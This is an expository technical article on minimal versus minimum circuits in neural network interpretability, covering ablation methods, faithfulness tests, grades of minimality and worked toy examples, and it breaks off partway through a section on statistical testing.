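# Minimal and Minimum Circuits in Neural Network Interpretability

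## What is a circuit in a neural network?

A circuit is a part of a neural network that reproduces some behaviour of the whole network when everything else is switched off. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, a branch of machine learning research that studies the computation inside a trained network to work out how it arrives at its outputs. Modern networks are far too large to analyse in full, so researchers pick one narrow behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and look for the few parts of the network that produce it.

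Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, gave the word "circuit" its present use. They studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, and found neurons that respond to curved lines at particular angles. They used the weights leading into such a neuron to work out how it builds on simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers. They called a set of such features and the weighted connections between them a circuit, often with fewer than a dozen features. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, applied the idea to a language model, GPT-2 small. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary", the indirect object of the sentence. Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the parts that carry information from one word to another. This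 circuit became a standard test case for later work.

### Components and the computational graph

To define a circuit, researchers first represent the network as a computational graph, G, whose nodes are steps of the computation and whose edges show which steps feed into which others. A circuit, C, is a subgraph of G. Researchers must choose the components, which are the units they may keep or remove. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) leaves the level of detail to the user, so a node may stand for a neuron, an attention head or one of the filters that an image network slides across a picture.

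Language models such as GPT-2 are transformers. A transformer splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token. Each layer adds to these vectors in two steps. First, attention heads add information from other tokens. Then a block of ordinary neurons, called an MLP, processes each token separately and adds the result. The graph of GPT-2 small has 156 nodes, plus its input and output, if each head and each MLP counts as one node, and tens of thousands if each neuron does.

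Edges can also serve as components, and they give finer control. Removing a head changes what every later part of the network receives, whereas removing one edge changes the signal for a single receiver. Circuit sizes can't be compared when they are counted in different units. Wang and colleagues counted 26 heads, while Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted 963 edges when they wrote the same published circuit as a set of connections in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*

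The choice of components also determines which parts of the model can never be removed. Wang and colleagues intervened only on attention heads, so every MLP stays in place when the 26 heads in their circuit run. Knocking out all the MLPs after the first makes the model unable to do the task.

Many neurons respond to unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Some researchers therefore build circuits from features instead of single neurons. They train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the activations as a longer list of features, with only a few active at a time. The advantage of features over neurons may be smaller than it seemed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares circuits made of the activations of an MLP's neurons with circuits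 made of coordinates of the MLP's output vector, which is those activations multiplied by a matrix. For subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, the circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller. With a better way of ranking the neurons, they were also about as small as circuits made of learned features.

A very fine-grained graph can still yield a small circuit. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code with most of the weights held at zero, and treated each remaining weight as an edge. One of their circuits, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, picks the right quotation mark to close a string. One neuron in the first MLP fires on any quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second's to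 the end of the string.

### Running a circuit

The components in a circuit C need values for all their inputs, including those that come from outside C. To run C, researchers therefore run the whole network and replace all activations outside C with substitute values, which is called ablation. Zero ablation replaces each activation with 0, mean ablation uses the component's average activation over some set of inputs, and resample ablation, or patching, uses the component's activation on a different input.

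The choice matters even in a tiny network. One such network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden neurons, a = x₁ and b = 4 + x₂, and the output y = max(0, a + b − 5). On the inputs of interest, (3, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), b is 4, 5 and 6, and the network outputs 2, 1 and 3. The circuit that keeps a and ablates b can be run on (3, 0), where the whole network outputs 2.

| Value put in for b | Circuit's output | Gap to the network |
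|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero ablation) | max(0, 3 + 0 − 5) = 0 | 2 |
| 5 (mean ablation) | max(0, 3 + 5 − 5) = 3 | 1 |
| 6 (patched from the input (2, 2)) | max(0, 3 + 6 − 5) = 4 | 2 |

On these inputs b is always at least 4, which offsets most of the −5. Zero ablation shuts the output off because it removes this constant part, which has little to do with x₂. Wang and colleagues rejected zero ablation because zero is an arbitrary value and later nodes may use a component's average activation as a hidden constant. They instead replaced activations with their means over sentences with three unrelated names. Means over the original sentences would have kept some of the information the task needs, such as the fact that one name occurs twice.

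A substitute value thus has two effects, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. It deletes what the component carried about the present input, and it may also insert false information, as the patched 6 does when it makes the output neuron respond as if x₂ were 2. To limit spoofing, Li and Janson search for the constant that increases the loss least. That constant is the mean in the small example, but usually not in GPT-2 small. For the median head or MLP on the indirect-object task, the best constant caused 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation and 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation, so most of the loss from those two methods came from spoofing.

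### The faithfulness test

Someone has to decide how close is close enough. Let Φ(C, G) be a test that answers yes or no to the question whether the circuit C matches the network G. A typical Φ answers yes exactly when

average over x in D of d( f_G(x), f_C(x) ) ≤ τ

where f_G(x) is the network's output on the input x and f_C(x) is the circuit's output under the chosen ablation. A circuit that passes is faithful; papers on computational complexity call it sufficient. The test has four ingredients: the inputs D, the output measure d, the ablation and the tolerance τ.

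The inputs are usually a sample of prompts. Wang and colleagues generated theirs from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. The choice of sample can affect which circuit is found. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites earlier work in which one search method returned very different circuits when the prompts were merely paraphrased, and it proposes a way to guarantee stability against such changes. Averaging over the sample can also hide large errors. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the indirect-object circuit matches GPT-2 on average but differs widely from it on many individual prompts.

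For the output measure there are two common choices. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, its logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John". KL divergence compares the full probability distributions:

D_KL(p_G ‖ p_C) = Σₜ p_G(t) · ln( p_G(t) / p_C(t) )

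The KL divergence is zero when the distributions agree. Suppose the network gives "Mary", "John" and "the" the probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and a circuit gives them 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is ln 3 in both cases, so the circuit matches the network perfectly on that measure. But the KL divergence is about 0.33, and the circuit's most probable next word is "the" instead of "Mary". A third option, used by Gao and colleagues, is to score the circuit on the task itself instead of comparing it with the network's outputs, so that reproducing the network's mistakes does not raise its score.

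The tolerance turns a score into a verdict. GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 3.56 on the indirect-object task, and the circuit of Wang and colleagues comes within 0.46 of it, or 87% of the full value. That passes at a tolerance of 0.5 and fails at 0.4. Many papers rescale the measure, so that 0 stands for the network with everything ablated and 1 for the intact network. Arora and colleagues define faithfulness as

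( m(C) − m(∅) ) / ( m(G) − m(∅) )

where m is the average logit difference and ∅ the empty circuit. Faithfulness scores can go past 1. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) gives the reason: the neurons outside a circuit may on balance push against the answer, and the circuit then does better without them. A sensible tolerance bounds the score from both sides.

In the two-neuron network, changing any one ingredient can change whether a circuit passes. On the input (3, 0), with the absolute gap as the measure and a tolerance of 1, the circuit that keeps only a passes under mean ablation and fails under zero ablation. At a tolerance of 0.5, it also fails under mean ablation, unless the input is (1, 1), where its output matches the full network's exactly. With the patched value of 6, it fails at a tolerance of 1 but passes if the measure is only whether the output is above zero.

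### Why "the circuit for a task" is incomplete

Miller and colleagues show the same dependence in a transformer whose algorithm is known in advance because a compiler wrote the program into its weights. At each position in a text, the program computes the fraction of characters so far that are the letter x. One edge, from the input to an attention head, carries only the tokens' positions, which are the same for every text of a given length. Patching that edge from another text therefore changes nothing, so the edge can be left out of the circuit. Zero ablation destroys the position information, so under that method the edge has to stay. An earlier evaluation treated the zero-ablation circuit as the right answer, and the three search methods it tested, which used or approximated patching, all seemed to fall short. When scored against the patching circuit, with edges as the components throughout,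 all three recovered it perfectly.

Both answers are valid because the two kinds of ablation test different things. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with the indirect-object task. Zero ablation suits a researcher who wants the circuit to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all. Mean ablation suits one who assumes the model will produce a name and wants to isolate how it chooses which one.

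The published figure of 87% depends just as much on method. The score rose substantially when Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead of nodes. Patching gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating every token position gave lower scores than ablating only those that the circuit leaves out. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging also gave a much higher figure than averaging first and then computing the percentage.

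Geng and colleagues asked whether this affects the choice between circuits of equal size. They made variants of published circuits by swapping components in and out, ranked pairs of variants by KL divergence, and compared the ranking with performance on new prompts. In a task where the model must complete a span of years with a later year, the worse circuit ranked higher in 4.4% of pairs under patching and 53.4% under zero ablation. Their performance measure also relies on patching, so the second figure partly reflects a disagreement between the two ablations. Still, the results show that the choice of ablation can change which circuit a researcher reports. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, ask researchers to state which kind of circuit they report, how they extracted it and how they compare it with others.

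### One input or every input

Of the four ingredients, the inputs have the widest range. Single-input faithfulness, at one end, requires the circuit to match the network on one given input. *Sparse Transformer* uses this standard, with a separate circuit for each of 16 prompts in the style of children's stories. All-input faithfulness, at the other end, requires a match on every possible input. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) calls the two "local" and "global". A circuit that is faithful on one input can be far off on another. In the two-neuron network, the circuit that keeps only a, with b at its mean of 5, is exact on (1, 1), but on (3, 10) it gives 3 and the network gives 12.

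Most studies of language models fall in between, using a sample of prompts in the hope that it represents the rest. Hadad and colleagues also take a middle course, but they require the circuit to match the full network at every point of a continuous region around chosen inputs, which they check with software that proves properties of networks. In their experiments on image networks, circuits that had looked faithful on sampled points stopped matching the network after tiny changes to the input.

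### Why researchers want small circuits

The whole network always reproduces its own behaviour, so faithfulness alone cannot identify a useful circuit, and size must also be considered. According to Adolfi and colleagues, people want a circuit to provide a short description of how the behaviour comes about and a precise way to predict or control it.

Small circuits have helped researchers predict and change what a model does. Gao and colleagues found from a small circuit that their model determines how to close nested lists by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. They inferred that long lists would dilute the signal and cause errors, and the model did fail on them. Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons in Llama that represent one step in a chain of reasoning, such as which state a city is in, and changed the model's answer by adjusting them. It would be much harder to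 know which components to adjust if there were thousands. Still, Gao and colleagues call size only a proxy for interpretability, and each circuit they explained took them about a day of work.

They also say that they look for the smallest circuit that reaches their target, though their search left in a few nodes with negligible effect, which they removed by hand. Other papers use "minimality" to mean a circuit's size, which *MechRL* (2026) measures as the number of edges in the circuit and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) as the share of the network's edges that it keeps. Measuring size does not establish whether a circuit is small enough. A circuit may qualify because it is irreducible, meaning that removing anything from it makes it fail the test, or because it is the smallest, meaning that no other circuit in the network passes the same test with fewer components.

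## What is the difference between a minimal and a minimum circuit?

A minimal circuit is a faithful circuit that has no smaller faithful circuit inside it. A minimum circuit is a faithful circuit with the fewest components of any faithful circuit in the network. Whether a circuit is minimal depends only on its own parts and the faithfulness test, but whether it is minimum also depends on every other circuit in the network, including those that share no components with it. Every minimum circuit is minimal, but a minimal circuit can be far larger than the minimum.

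Adolfi and colleagues distinguish the two terms this way and add a weaker notion, the quasi-minimal circuit, which a fast algorithm can find for a given set of inputs. Hadad and colleagues add a fourth notion, local minimality, which falls between quasi-minimal and minimal. They call minimal circuits "subset-minimal" and minimum circuits "cardinally-minimal".

### The four grades

All four definitions start from a circuit C that passes the faithfulness test Φ. C \ S is C without the set of components S, and C \ {i} is C without the single component i. If C \ {i} fails the test, i is a breaking point of C.

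| Grade | What must hold for the faithful circuit C |
|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | C \ {i} fails for at least one known component i of C |
| Locally minimal | C \ {i} fails for every component i of C |
| Minimal | C \ S fails for every non-empty set S of components of C |
| Minimum | No faithful circuit in G has fewer components than C |

Each grade implies the one above it in the table. If a minimum circuit C were not minimal, then C \ S would be faithful for some non-empty set S of its components. But C \ S has fewer components than C, which contradicts C being minimum. A minimal circuit is locally minimal because a single component is a non-empty set. A locally minimal circuit is quasi-minimal because any of its components can serve as the known breaking point.

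The last step fails for a circuit with no components, so Hadad and colleagues assume that the empty circuit is unfaithful. If it were faithful, the behaviour would persist even with the entire network ablated, and the test would be too loose to identify anything.

Every network has at least one circuit of each grade. The whole network passes the test, and a finite network has only finitely many circuits, so there must be a smallest faithful circuit. That circuit belongs to all four grades.

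Adolfi and colleagues match each grade of circuit with a use. A minimum circuit gives the shortest description of how a behaviour comes about. A minimal circuit lets a researcher predict that ablating any one of its neurons will stop the circuit from working. A quasi-minimal circuit supports that prediction only for one known neuron, its breaking point, and any number of its other neurons may be superfluous.

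### A network that separates the grades

Hadad and colleagues illustrate the grades with a network of six nodes and two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. The network combines its nodes with the operation "exclusive or", written ⊕, which gives 1 when an odd number of the values are 1 and gives 0 otherwise. The nodes have these values:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
- v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

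The output is v₁ ⊕ v₂ ⊕ v₃ ⊕ v₄ ⊕ v₅ ⊕ v₆. Two equal values cancel under ⊕, so v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅. Since v₆ is always 0, the output is x₂. A node outside the circuit contributes 0. A circuit is faithful if it outputs x₂ for all four combinations of inputs.

| Faithful circuit | What happens when nodes are missing | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|
| {v₁, v₆} | Without v₆ it still works; without v₁ it always gives 0 | Quasi-minimal |
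| {v₁, v₂, v₃} | Every single removal breaks it, but v₂ and v₃ can go together | Locally minimal |
| {v₂, v₄} | v₂ alone gives x₁, and v₄ alone gives x₁ ⊕ x₂ | Minimal |
| {v₁} | Nothing smaller is left except the empty circuit | Minimum |

The pair {v₂, v₄} works because x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂. It computes the right answer differently from v₁, and neither circuit contains the other. A researcher who found this pair could not remove either node without breaking the circuit, even though it has twice as many nodes as necessary.

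Hadad and colleagues use {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} as their example of a quasi-minimal circuit, the lowest grade. It is quasi-minimal because removing v₁ breaks it. It is also locally minimal, because removing any other component alone also breaks it, so they are mistaken in saying that it meets none of the stricter definitions. Without v₂, nothing cancels v₃, and the output becomes x₁ ⊕ x₂. Removing v₃ has the same effect, and removing either v₄ or v₅ changes the output to x₁. The circuit is not minimal, because v₂ and v₃ can be removed together without breaking it, as can v₄ and v₅. The pair {v₁, v₆} is a better example because it is quasi-minimal but meets none of the stricter definitions.

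The network's six nodes give 64 possible circuits. Ignoring v₆, a circuit can compute x₂ in two ways. It can keep v₁, along with both or neither of v₂ and v₃ and both or neither of v₄ and v₅, which gives four circuits. Or it can drop v₁ and keep exactly one node from each of those pairs, which gives four more. Adding v₆ to any of these eight does not change the result, so 16 circuits are faithful.

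All 16 circuits are quasi-minimal. The eight without v₆ are locally minimal, because removing any one node from them leaves a value uncancelled or loses x₂. Three of those eight are not minimal, because they contain v₁ and other nodes. The remaining five, {v₁} and the four mixed pairs, are minimal, but only {v₁} is minimum.

### The ambiguity of "no component can be removed"

People often explain a minimal circuit as one from which no component can be removed. This can mean that no single component can be removed, which is local minimality, or that no combination of components can be removed, which is minimality. The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} is locally minimal but not minimal.

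The two readings differ greatly in how much a researcher would have to check. For a circuit of 26 attention heads, the size of the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, the first reading requires testing 26 removals, one for each head. The second requires testing the removal of every non-empty set of heads, and there are 2²⁶ − 1, or 67,108,863, such sets.

The ambiguity occurs even in the papers that define the terms. A summary table by Adolfi and colleagues describes a minimal circuit as one in which ablating any neuron breaks the behaviour, but this is also true of locally minimal circuits. Their formal definition is stricter and requires that ablating any non-empty set of neurons breaks the behaviour.

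Hadad and colleagues' definition of subset-minimality has a different flaw. It requires C \ S to fail the test for every proper subset S of C. This includes the empty set, whose removal leaves C unchanged. Since C passes the test, the definition, taken literally, excludes every circuit. Requiring S to be non-empty fixes this.

Other papers use the terms more loosely. *TinySQL* (2025), which studies models that turn English into database queries, calls a circuit locally minimal if removing or editing its components cannot produce a smaller one. This wording does not limit removals to one at a time, so it is closer to what Hadad and colleagues call minimality than to their local minimality. The paper then reports only each circuit's size as a share of the model's components, which is 22.5% in one case.

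*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) puts the word "minimal" in brackets when it describes circuits. It then drops the requirement, saying that Adolfi and colleagues showed minimal circuits to be intractable to find. Adolfi and colleagues' hardness results apply to minimum circuits and to minimal circuits below a given size. They list the computational complexity of finding a minimal circuit of any size as an open problem.

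The gap between locally minimal and minimal is not peculiar to exclusive or. Hadad and colleagues also give an example with ordinary neurons and zero ablation. Two hidden neurons each compute max(0, x), a third passes on x itself, and the output neuron computes

output = first − second + third

For any x between 0 and 1, the first two neurons cancel and the output is x. Removing only the first neuron changes the output to −x + x = 0, removing only the second changes it to 2x, and removing only the third changes it to 0. The whole network is therefore locally minimal. Yet removing both of the first two neurons leaves the output unchanged, because the third alone outputs x.

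Hadad and colleagues extend the example by adding more cancelling pairs. With m pairs, a locally minimal circuit has 2m + 1 hidden neurons, although one would be enough. A locally minimal circuit can therefore contain arbitrarily many unnecessary neurons. This cannot happen under a monotone test, where adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful.

### The ten-neuron example

A minimal circuit can be larger than necessary even when no neurons cancel. Adolfi and colleagues translate a graph, which is a set of points with lines between some of them, into a neural network. The network's smallest possible circuits correspond to cliques, which are groups of points where every pair is joined by a line. The researchers use this construction to prove that minimum circuits are hard to find, and a small network based on it has minimal circuits of different sizes.

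One example is a network built from a graph with four points, numbered 1 to 4, and four lines, which join 1 to 2, 1 to 3, 2 to 3 and 3 to 4. Points 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle. The network has ten neurons: one for each point (a vertex neuron), one for each line (an edge neuron), an input neuron and an output neuron. All connections between neurons have a weight of 1.

| Layer | Neurons | Output of each neuron |
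|---|---|---|
| Input | one | 1 |
| Vertex | 1, 2, 3, 4 | max(0, input) |
| Edge | 12, 13, 23, 34 | max(0, sum of its two vertex neurons − 1) |
| Output | one | 1 if the sum of the edge neurons − 2 is above 0, otherwise 0 |

When the input is 1, every vertex neuron outputs 1 and every edge neuron outputs 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The output neuron receives 4, subtracts 2 and outputs 1. A circuit must reproduce this output. Every circuit keeps the input and output neurons, and any neuron left out is treated as outputting 0.

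An edge neuron is active only if both of its vertex neurons are present, because with one missing it gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The output neuron needs at least three active edge neurons, because 3 − 2 is above 0 and 2 − 2 is not. A faithful circuit therefore contains at least three edge neurons together with both vertex neurons of each. There are four ways to choose exactly three edge neurons.

| Edge neurons | Vertex neurons they need | Size with input and output |
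|---|---|---|
| 12, 13, 23 | 1, 2, 3 | 8 |
| 12, 13, 34 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 9 |
| 12, 23, 34 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 9 |
| 13, 23, 34 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 9 |

All four circuits are minimal. Each needs all three of its edge neurons to be active, so removing any edge or vertex neuron, or any combination of them, leaves too few active edge neurons. Only the first is a minimum circuit. Its three lines form a triangle and share their end points, so it needs only three vertex neurons, while any other three lines in this graph touch all four points and need four.

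To get from the nine-neuron circuit with edge neurons 12, 13 and 34 to the smaller circuit, a researcher has to replace edge neuron 34 with 23 and then remove vertex neuron 4, which is no longer needed. Removing neurons alone cannot produce the smaller circuit, because 23 is not in the nine-neuron circuit.

The network has three more faithful circuits. One is the whole network, and the other two are the triangle circuit with one idle neuron added, either vertex neuron 4 or edge neuron 34. These last two also have nine neurons, but they are not minimal. So two circuits in the same network can be the same size even if only one of them is minimal.

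A breaking point of a circuit need not be a breaking point of the whole network. In this example, edge neuron 12 is a breaking point of the triangle circuit, but ablating it in the whole network leaves three active edge neurons, and the output is still 1.

The same seven circuits are faithful whether the test covers only the input 1 or both possible inputs. This is because, when the input is 0, all the vertex and edge neurons and the output neuron output 0, whichever neurons are missing.

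### How large the difference can be

The two circuits in the ten-neuron example differ by one neuron, but larger graphs give larger differences. Suppose the output neuron needs ten active edge neurons. Five points that are all joined to one another supply them with only five vertex neurons, so the circuit has 10 + 5 + 2 = 17 neurons. If the same graph also has ten lines that share no end points, those lines need 20 vertex neurons and give a minimal circuit of 10 + 20 + 2 = 32 neurons. In this kind of network, the ratio of a minimal circuit's size to the minimum size is always below three, because each edge neuron needs at most two vertex neurons.

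Other networks have no such limit. Let the components be a and b₁ to bₙ, and let the network compute

a OR (b₁ AND b₂ AND … AND bₙ)

One output neuron can do this by giving a the weight n and each b the weight 1, subtracting n − 1 from the sum, and outputting 1 if the result is above 0. When all the components are 1, keeping only a gives n − (n − 1) = 1. Keeping only the b's also gives 1, but if one b is missing too, the result is 0.

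Not counting the output neuron, which every circuit keeps, {a} and {b₁, …, bₙ} are both minimal circuits. The first has one component and the second has n. If n = 1,000, a researcher could find a circuit in which every component is indispensable but which is 1,000 times as large as the minimum.

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) uses the case n = 2 for a related problem, finding input features that are enough to guarantee a model's prediction. Its function is x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃), with all three features equal to 1. Holding x₁ at 1 guarantees the output, and so does holding both x₂ and x₃ at 1. Neither set would still guarantee the output if a feature were removed, although one set is twice as large as the other.

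The size of the difference also depends on the faithfulness test. If a and the b's all copy the same input, the two circuits above remain faithful when that input is 0. If each component instead has its own input and the test covers every combination of inputs, only the whole network is faithful, because a circuit without a fails when a is 1 and all the b's are 0, and a circuit missing any of the b's fails when a is 0 and all the b's are 1. The whole network is then the only minimal circuit and therefore also the minimum.

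### Ordering by inclusion and ordering by count

Minimal and minimum circuits rest on different ways of comparing circuits. Minimality uses inclusion, which ranks one circuit below another if the second contains all the components of the first and at least one more. Inclusion cannot rank many pairs, such as {a} and {b₁, …, bₙ}, because neither circuit contains the other. A minimal circuit is a faithful circuit with no faithful circuit below it, and there can be many. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls these circuits "incomparable" and aims to recover all of them instead of only one.

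The second way is to count components, which lets us compare the sizes of any two circuits, whether or not they overlap. A minimum circuit is a faithful circuit with the fewest components.

If a network has only one minimal circuit, that circuit is also the only minimum circuit, because every minimum circuit is minimal. A minimal circuit can therefore be larger than a minimum one only when the network has at least two minimal circuits, and even then they may all be the same size.

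For the same reason, a network can have more than one minimum circuit. Suppose we add a line from point 2 to point 4 in the graph behind the ten-neuron example, and add the matching edge neuron, 24, to the network. The graph now has two triangles, one on points 1, 2 and 3 and the other on points 2, 3 and 4. Each of the ten ways to choose three of the five edge neurons gives a minimal circuit. The two triangles give circuits of eight neurons, and the other eight choices give circuits of nine. The network therefore has two minimum circuits, and their size gives no reason to prefer either as the explanation of the behaviour.

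The minimum circuit also depends on what is counted as a component. Take the network a OR (b₁ AND b₂), where a is a block of five neurons, all necessary for its output, and b₁ and b₂ are single neurons. If the block counts as one component, the minimum circuit is {a}, with one component compared to two for {b₁, b₂}. If each neuron counts as a component, the minimum circuit is {b₁, b₂}, with two components compared to five for the block. Both circuits are minimal in either case.

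## How do researchers test whether a published circuit is minimal?

Most published circuits have too many possible combinations of removals to check them all, so researchers use tests that try only some. The best-known tests come from Wang and colleagues' indirect-object study, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* still treats them as standard in 2026. A circuit can pass the one called a minimality test and still contain a much smaller faithful circuit.

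### The three criteria of the indirect-object study

Wang and colleagues measure a circuit's performance by F(C), its average logit difference. They judge a circuit C of the network G by three criteria:

- Faithfulness: |F(G) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: |F(G \ K) − F(C \ K)| is small for every set K of components of C.
- Minimality: for every component v of C, there is a set K of other components of C for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

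A complete circuit keeps behaving like the network when both lose the same set of components, K. Faithfulness is the special case where K is empty. The quantity in the third criterion, the minimality score of v, measures how much difference v makes once K is removed. A researcher may choose a different K for each v and needs only one that gives a high score. The formula for this score in the paper's running text has a misprint, so the version here is the one Wang and colleagues give with their results.

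### Backup heads and the purpose of K

In the last step of the indirect-object circuit, three attention heads called name movers copy the right name to the output. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, though they had expected the behaviour to collapse. Other heads, which had contributed little before, now copied the name instead. They added the eight strongest of these to the circuit as "backup name movers". They suspect that the backups result from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network so that it learns to work without them.

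Backup heads make the results of any test that removes one component from an otherwise intact circuit misleading. In a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, Niels (no surname given) and Iván Arcuschin illustrate this with a small network. Component A does half of a task, and either B₁ or B₂ can do the other half, but B₁ suppresses B₂ while B₁ is present.

| Circuit | F |
|---|---|
| {A, B₁, B₂}, the whole network | 1 |
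| {A, B₁} | 1 |
| {A, B₂} | 1 |
| {A}, {B₁}, {B₂} or {B₁, B₂} | 0.5 |
| Empty circuit | 0 |

Removing B₁ from the whole network does not change F, because B₂ compensates. But if we first remove K = {B₂}, removing B₁ then lowers F from 1 to 0.5. B₁ therefore has a minimality score of 0.5, and so does B₂ by the same reasoning. The whole network passes all three criteria.

The two minimal circuits, {A, B₁} and {A, B₂}, both fail the completeness criterion. When B₁ is removed, for example, the first circuit drops to 0.5 while the network stays at 1. So no circuit in this network is both complete and minimal in the sense of the previous section. Wang and colleagues wanted their circuit to include the backups, and such a circuit can pass a minimality criterion that uses K.

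### What the minimality score leaves open

Wang and colleagues explain their criteria with a network that runs two identical, separate subcircuits, C₁ and C₂, and combines their results with OR. They call the union of the two minimal because every component of C₁ becomes indispensable once K = C₂ is removed, and vice versa. But the union is not minimal in the strict sense, because C₁ is faithful by itself. Nor is it quasi-minimal, because it has no breaking point. If any single component is removed, the other subcircuit still produces the answer. Passing the criterion therefore does not establish any of the four grades.

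The published circuit has the same weakness. Wang and colleagues also tested a "naive" circuit with 13 of the 26 heads, leaving out the backup heads and the two negative name movers, which make the right answer less likely. Its average logit difference was within about 0.1 of the network's, while the full circuit's was 0.46 away. On this measure, any tolerance loose enough to include the 26-head circuit also includes the 13-head one.

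Wang and colleagues preferred the larger circuit because the naive one was clearly incomplete. When they removed certain classes of heads from both the network and the naive circuit, the network did much better. The larger circuit passed this test. But when they built the set of removed heads, K, one head at a time to make the mismatch as large as possible, they found gaps of up to 3.09 for the larger circuit, or 87% of the network's logit difference, and similarly large gaps for the naive circuit. The extra heads therefore provided only part of the completeness that was meant to justify them.

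All 26 heads passed the minimality criterion, with scores of at least 1% of the network's logit difference. That is a low threshold, and the lowest-scoring heads met it under unusual conditions. For two of the backup heads, Wang and colleagues first removed the other name-moving heads and the negative ones, which left a logit difference of only 0.45. Removing the head being tested then lowered it to 0.41. This is evidence that the head has some effect, but it comes from a circuit that could barely do the task any more.

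The score also ignores the direction of the change. With two of the three name movers gone, removing the third raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, and this improvement counted as evidence that the circuit needs the head.

*Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) restates the criteria in a way that makes their purpose clearer. It calls a parameter relevant if changing it affects the behaviour in at least one ablated version of the network. A minimal circuit then contains only relevant parameters, and a complete circuit contains all of them. The only circuit that is both minimal and complete is the set of all relevant parameters. This set includes every parameter that can contribute to the behaviour, and it may be far larger than what the network needs to produce it.

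### Components that cancel

Niels and Iván's main objection holds even without backups. Their second network has a component A that performs the task perfectly and two components with constant outputs, +1 and −1. The output node adds all three values. The constants cancel when both are present, but the output is wrong if only one is. F is therefore 1 for {A, +1, −1} and {A}, and 0 for every other circuit.

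The whole network is faithful and complete by definition. It also passes the minimality criterion with K empty, because removing any one component lowers F from 1 to 0. But {A}, which is a third the size of the network, also passes all three criteria. It is faithful, and without A both the circuit and the network score 0. A circuit can therefore pass all three criteria even when a smaller circuit inside it also passes.

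Dropping K would not help, because the whole network is also locally minimal, like the cancelling neurons in the previous section. Niels and Iván conclude that researchers should compute the score for every subset of components rather than for each individual component.

They also point out that {A, −1} fails at the task but passes the minimality criterion. Removing −1 raises F from 0 to 1, and a large improvement scores as high as a large loss.

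The definitions in *Bigram Subnetworks* would favour the larger of the two approved circuits. Removing either constant breaks the full network, so both constants are relevant and {A} is incomplete. That answer might suit someone who wants to know what could disturb the behaviour, but the two constants add up to zero, so including them distracts someone who wants to know how the network does the task.

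### Merging and splitting components

The result can also depend on how a researcher divides the same computation into components. Niels and Iván merge +1 and −1 into one component, O, whose output is always 0. Removing O never affects F, regardless of what else is removed first, so the network {A, O} fails the minimality criterion. Splitting O back into +1 and −1 makes the same network pass. One would expect smaller components to make the criterion harder to pass, because they give a researcher more ways to remove something superfluous.

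Their other example adds a component, Σ, to the three-component network. Σ sums the two constants and passes the result to the output. Niels and Iván argue that the network now fails the minimality test, since removing Σ removes the effect of both constants at once and leaves F at 1. They are right if researchers remove only one component at a time, but Σ passes under the full criterion of Wang and colleagues. With K = {−1}, the remaining constant makes the output wrong and F is 0, and removing Σ as well restores F to 1. Σ therefore passes because researchers can choose K, even though it contributes only a zero to the output.

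Strict minimality is a more sensible test when merged components are split, because splitting cannot make a circuit with superfluous components pass it. If a merged component is superfluous, the set of all its parts is still superfluous after the split, assuming that ablating the parts together has the same effect as ablating the whole. Splitting can also reveal superfluous parts in a circuit that looked minimal.

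With real models, researchers face a similar choice when they run a circuit made of edges. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares two ways of doing so. In edge-level evaluation, only the selected edges carry their normal signal. In source-level evaluation, all edges leaving a component carry their normal signal if the circuit includes any of them. If a circuit has two edges from the same attention head, removing one has no effect under source-level evaluation. The circuit therefore cannot be locally minimal under that method, even if both edges are necessary under edge-level evaluation.

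### A statistical test

A score of 1% is hard to interpret without knowing how much the score changes when a researcher removes something irrelevant. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, supplied that comparison. Their components are edges, and they measure the effect of removing an edge e from a circuit C by

δ(e, C) = average over x of | s(C, x) − s(C \ {e}, x) |

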